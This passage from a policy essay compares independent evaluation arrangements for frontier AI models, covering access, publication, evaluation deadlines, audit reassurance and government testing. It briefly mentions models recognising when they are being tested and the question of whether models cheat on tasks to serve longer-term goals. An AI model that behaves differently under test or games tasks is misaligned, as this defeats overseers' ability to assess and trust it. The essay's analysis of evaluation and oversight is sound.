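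Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, and the November agreement suggests it has not done so, at least not completely. But the damage to evaluation doesn't depend much on OpenAI's motive, because employees who aren't sure what they may tell an evaluator will tell her less. A written rule on what staff can share, agreed before the evaluator arrives, would protect them and also protect the company from real leaks.

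### Measured against the older fields

The five conditions from older fields are selection and payment of reviewers by an outside party, full access, freedom to publish, a duty to answer the findings, and the power to delay a decision. The table compares the American arrangements where they differ most.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Access | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
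| Hugging Face review | OpenAI | Transcripts and interviews, but not the main model | A detailed report, with notice of important redactions |
| Monitoring pilot | OpenAI | Code, documents and some staff | A broad summary, without independent notice of redactions |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Close to an employee's | METR's results, apart from required redactions |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | Different for each | Reports to come |
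| White House accord | Each company | Left to the company | No stated duty to publish |
| Illinois audit | The developer | All necessary materials | A summary and a redacted report |

None of them meets the first condition. METR's work at Anthropic comes closest on access. It probably goes deeper than the National Research Council's review of the Kansas laboratory, in which the reviewers worked mainly from documents. The Hugging Face review did better than the pilot on publication because readers could learn whether something important was missing.

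The duty to respond to assessors' findings is weak everywhere. Under the accord, a board committee must ensure that problems are fixed, but outsiders may never learn of the problems or the fixes. OpenAI did respond to the pilot's findings, but readers have to take its word that the fixes work. A second short visit to test them would have taken little effort.

No American evaluator can delay a release. AI evaluators often have to finish by a release date that the developer has set, whereas the Kansas laboratory had to wait for its reviewers. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days, got four, and cut the scope of its work to fit. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, gives 20 business days as the minimum that an independent evaluation often needs. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside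 evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. The Illinois audit won't help, because it is annual and an auditor may often be examining how a company handled a model that it has already replaced.

The European Commission could in principle meet all five conditions, since it can choose its own experts and seek a model's withdrawal, but how it uses those powers will matter more than the wording of the Act.

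### Is the science ready?

An independent evaluator can't measure a risk that no one can measure, and many evaluators doubt that their tests show what people want to know. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that it is very hard to be sure that results apply outside the setting of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that researchers can't yet evaluate even the simplest AI properly, and that adding tools and other agents makes the results more variable still. Test results are even less informative when models recognise that they are being tested.

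This is a strong objection to asking evaluators for a verdict on the total risk, but a weaker one to much of what they have actually done. The pilot's researchers found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring largely by examining software and asking questions, as engineers have done for decades. The missing filters at Anthropic were the same ordinary kind of problem. Mallen also thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks to serve some longer-term goal, so the tests have some value.

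A second worry is that audits reassure people too much, as the independent adviser's endorsement may have done with the Nimrod. How much reassurance a clean report deserves depends on how many flaws the auditor would have caught. Suppose that a developer's safety argument has a 10% chance of a serious flaw:

| Share of serious flaws the audit would catch | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|
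| 9 in 10 | 1.1% |
| 5 in 10 | 5.3% |
| 1 in 10 | 9.1% |

A compliance audit against the developer's own framework may well belong in the last row, because a company can keep every promise and still have a badly wrong safety argument. Auditors could reduce the false comfort by stating what they didn't examine, as Wijk and colleagues did at length. A public summary that leaves this out would be worse than the full report, and perhaps worse than publishing nothing.

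Some critics conclude that governments should do the testing, or at least compel it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have "all the bargaining power" and that only a legal mandate would change this. A government tester with legal powers could insist on access and wouldn't have to stay on good terms with the developer. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested models before release since 2024, but it does so by agreement with the companies and can't insist on access.

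Having a government run the assessment doesn't guarantee independence, as the Department of Homeland Security's assessments of its own Kansas laboratory showed. Governments also have to hire from the same small group of experts as everybody else, usually for less money. Licensed private verifiers, as in the draft federal bill, would draw on existing evaluators while giving the government some control over their quality. The draft's weakness is that developers would still choose and pay their verifiers. Developers could no longer shop for a lenient verifier if they paid a fee to the licensing agency and the agency assigned one.
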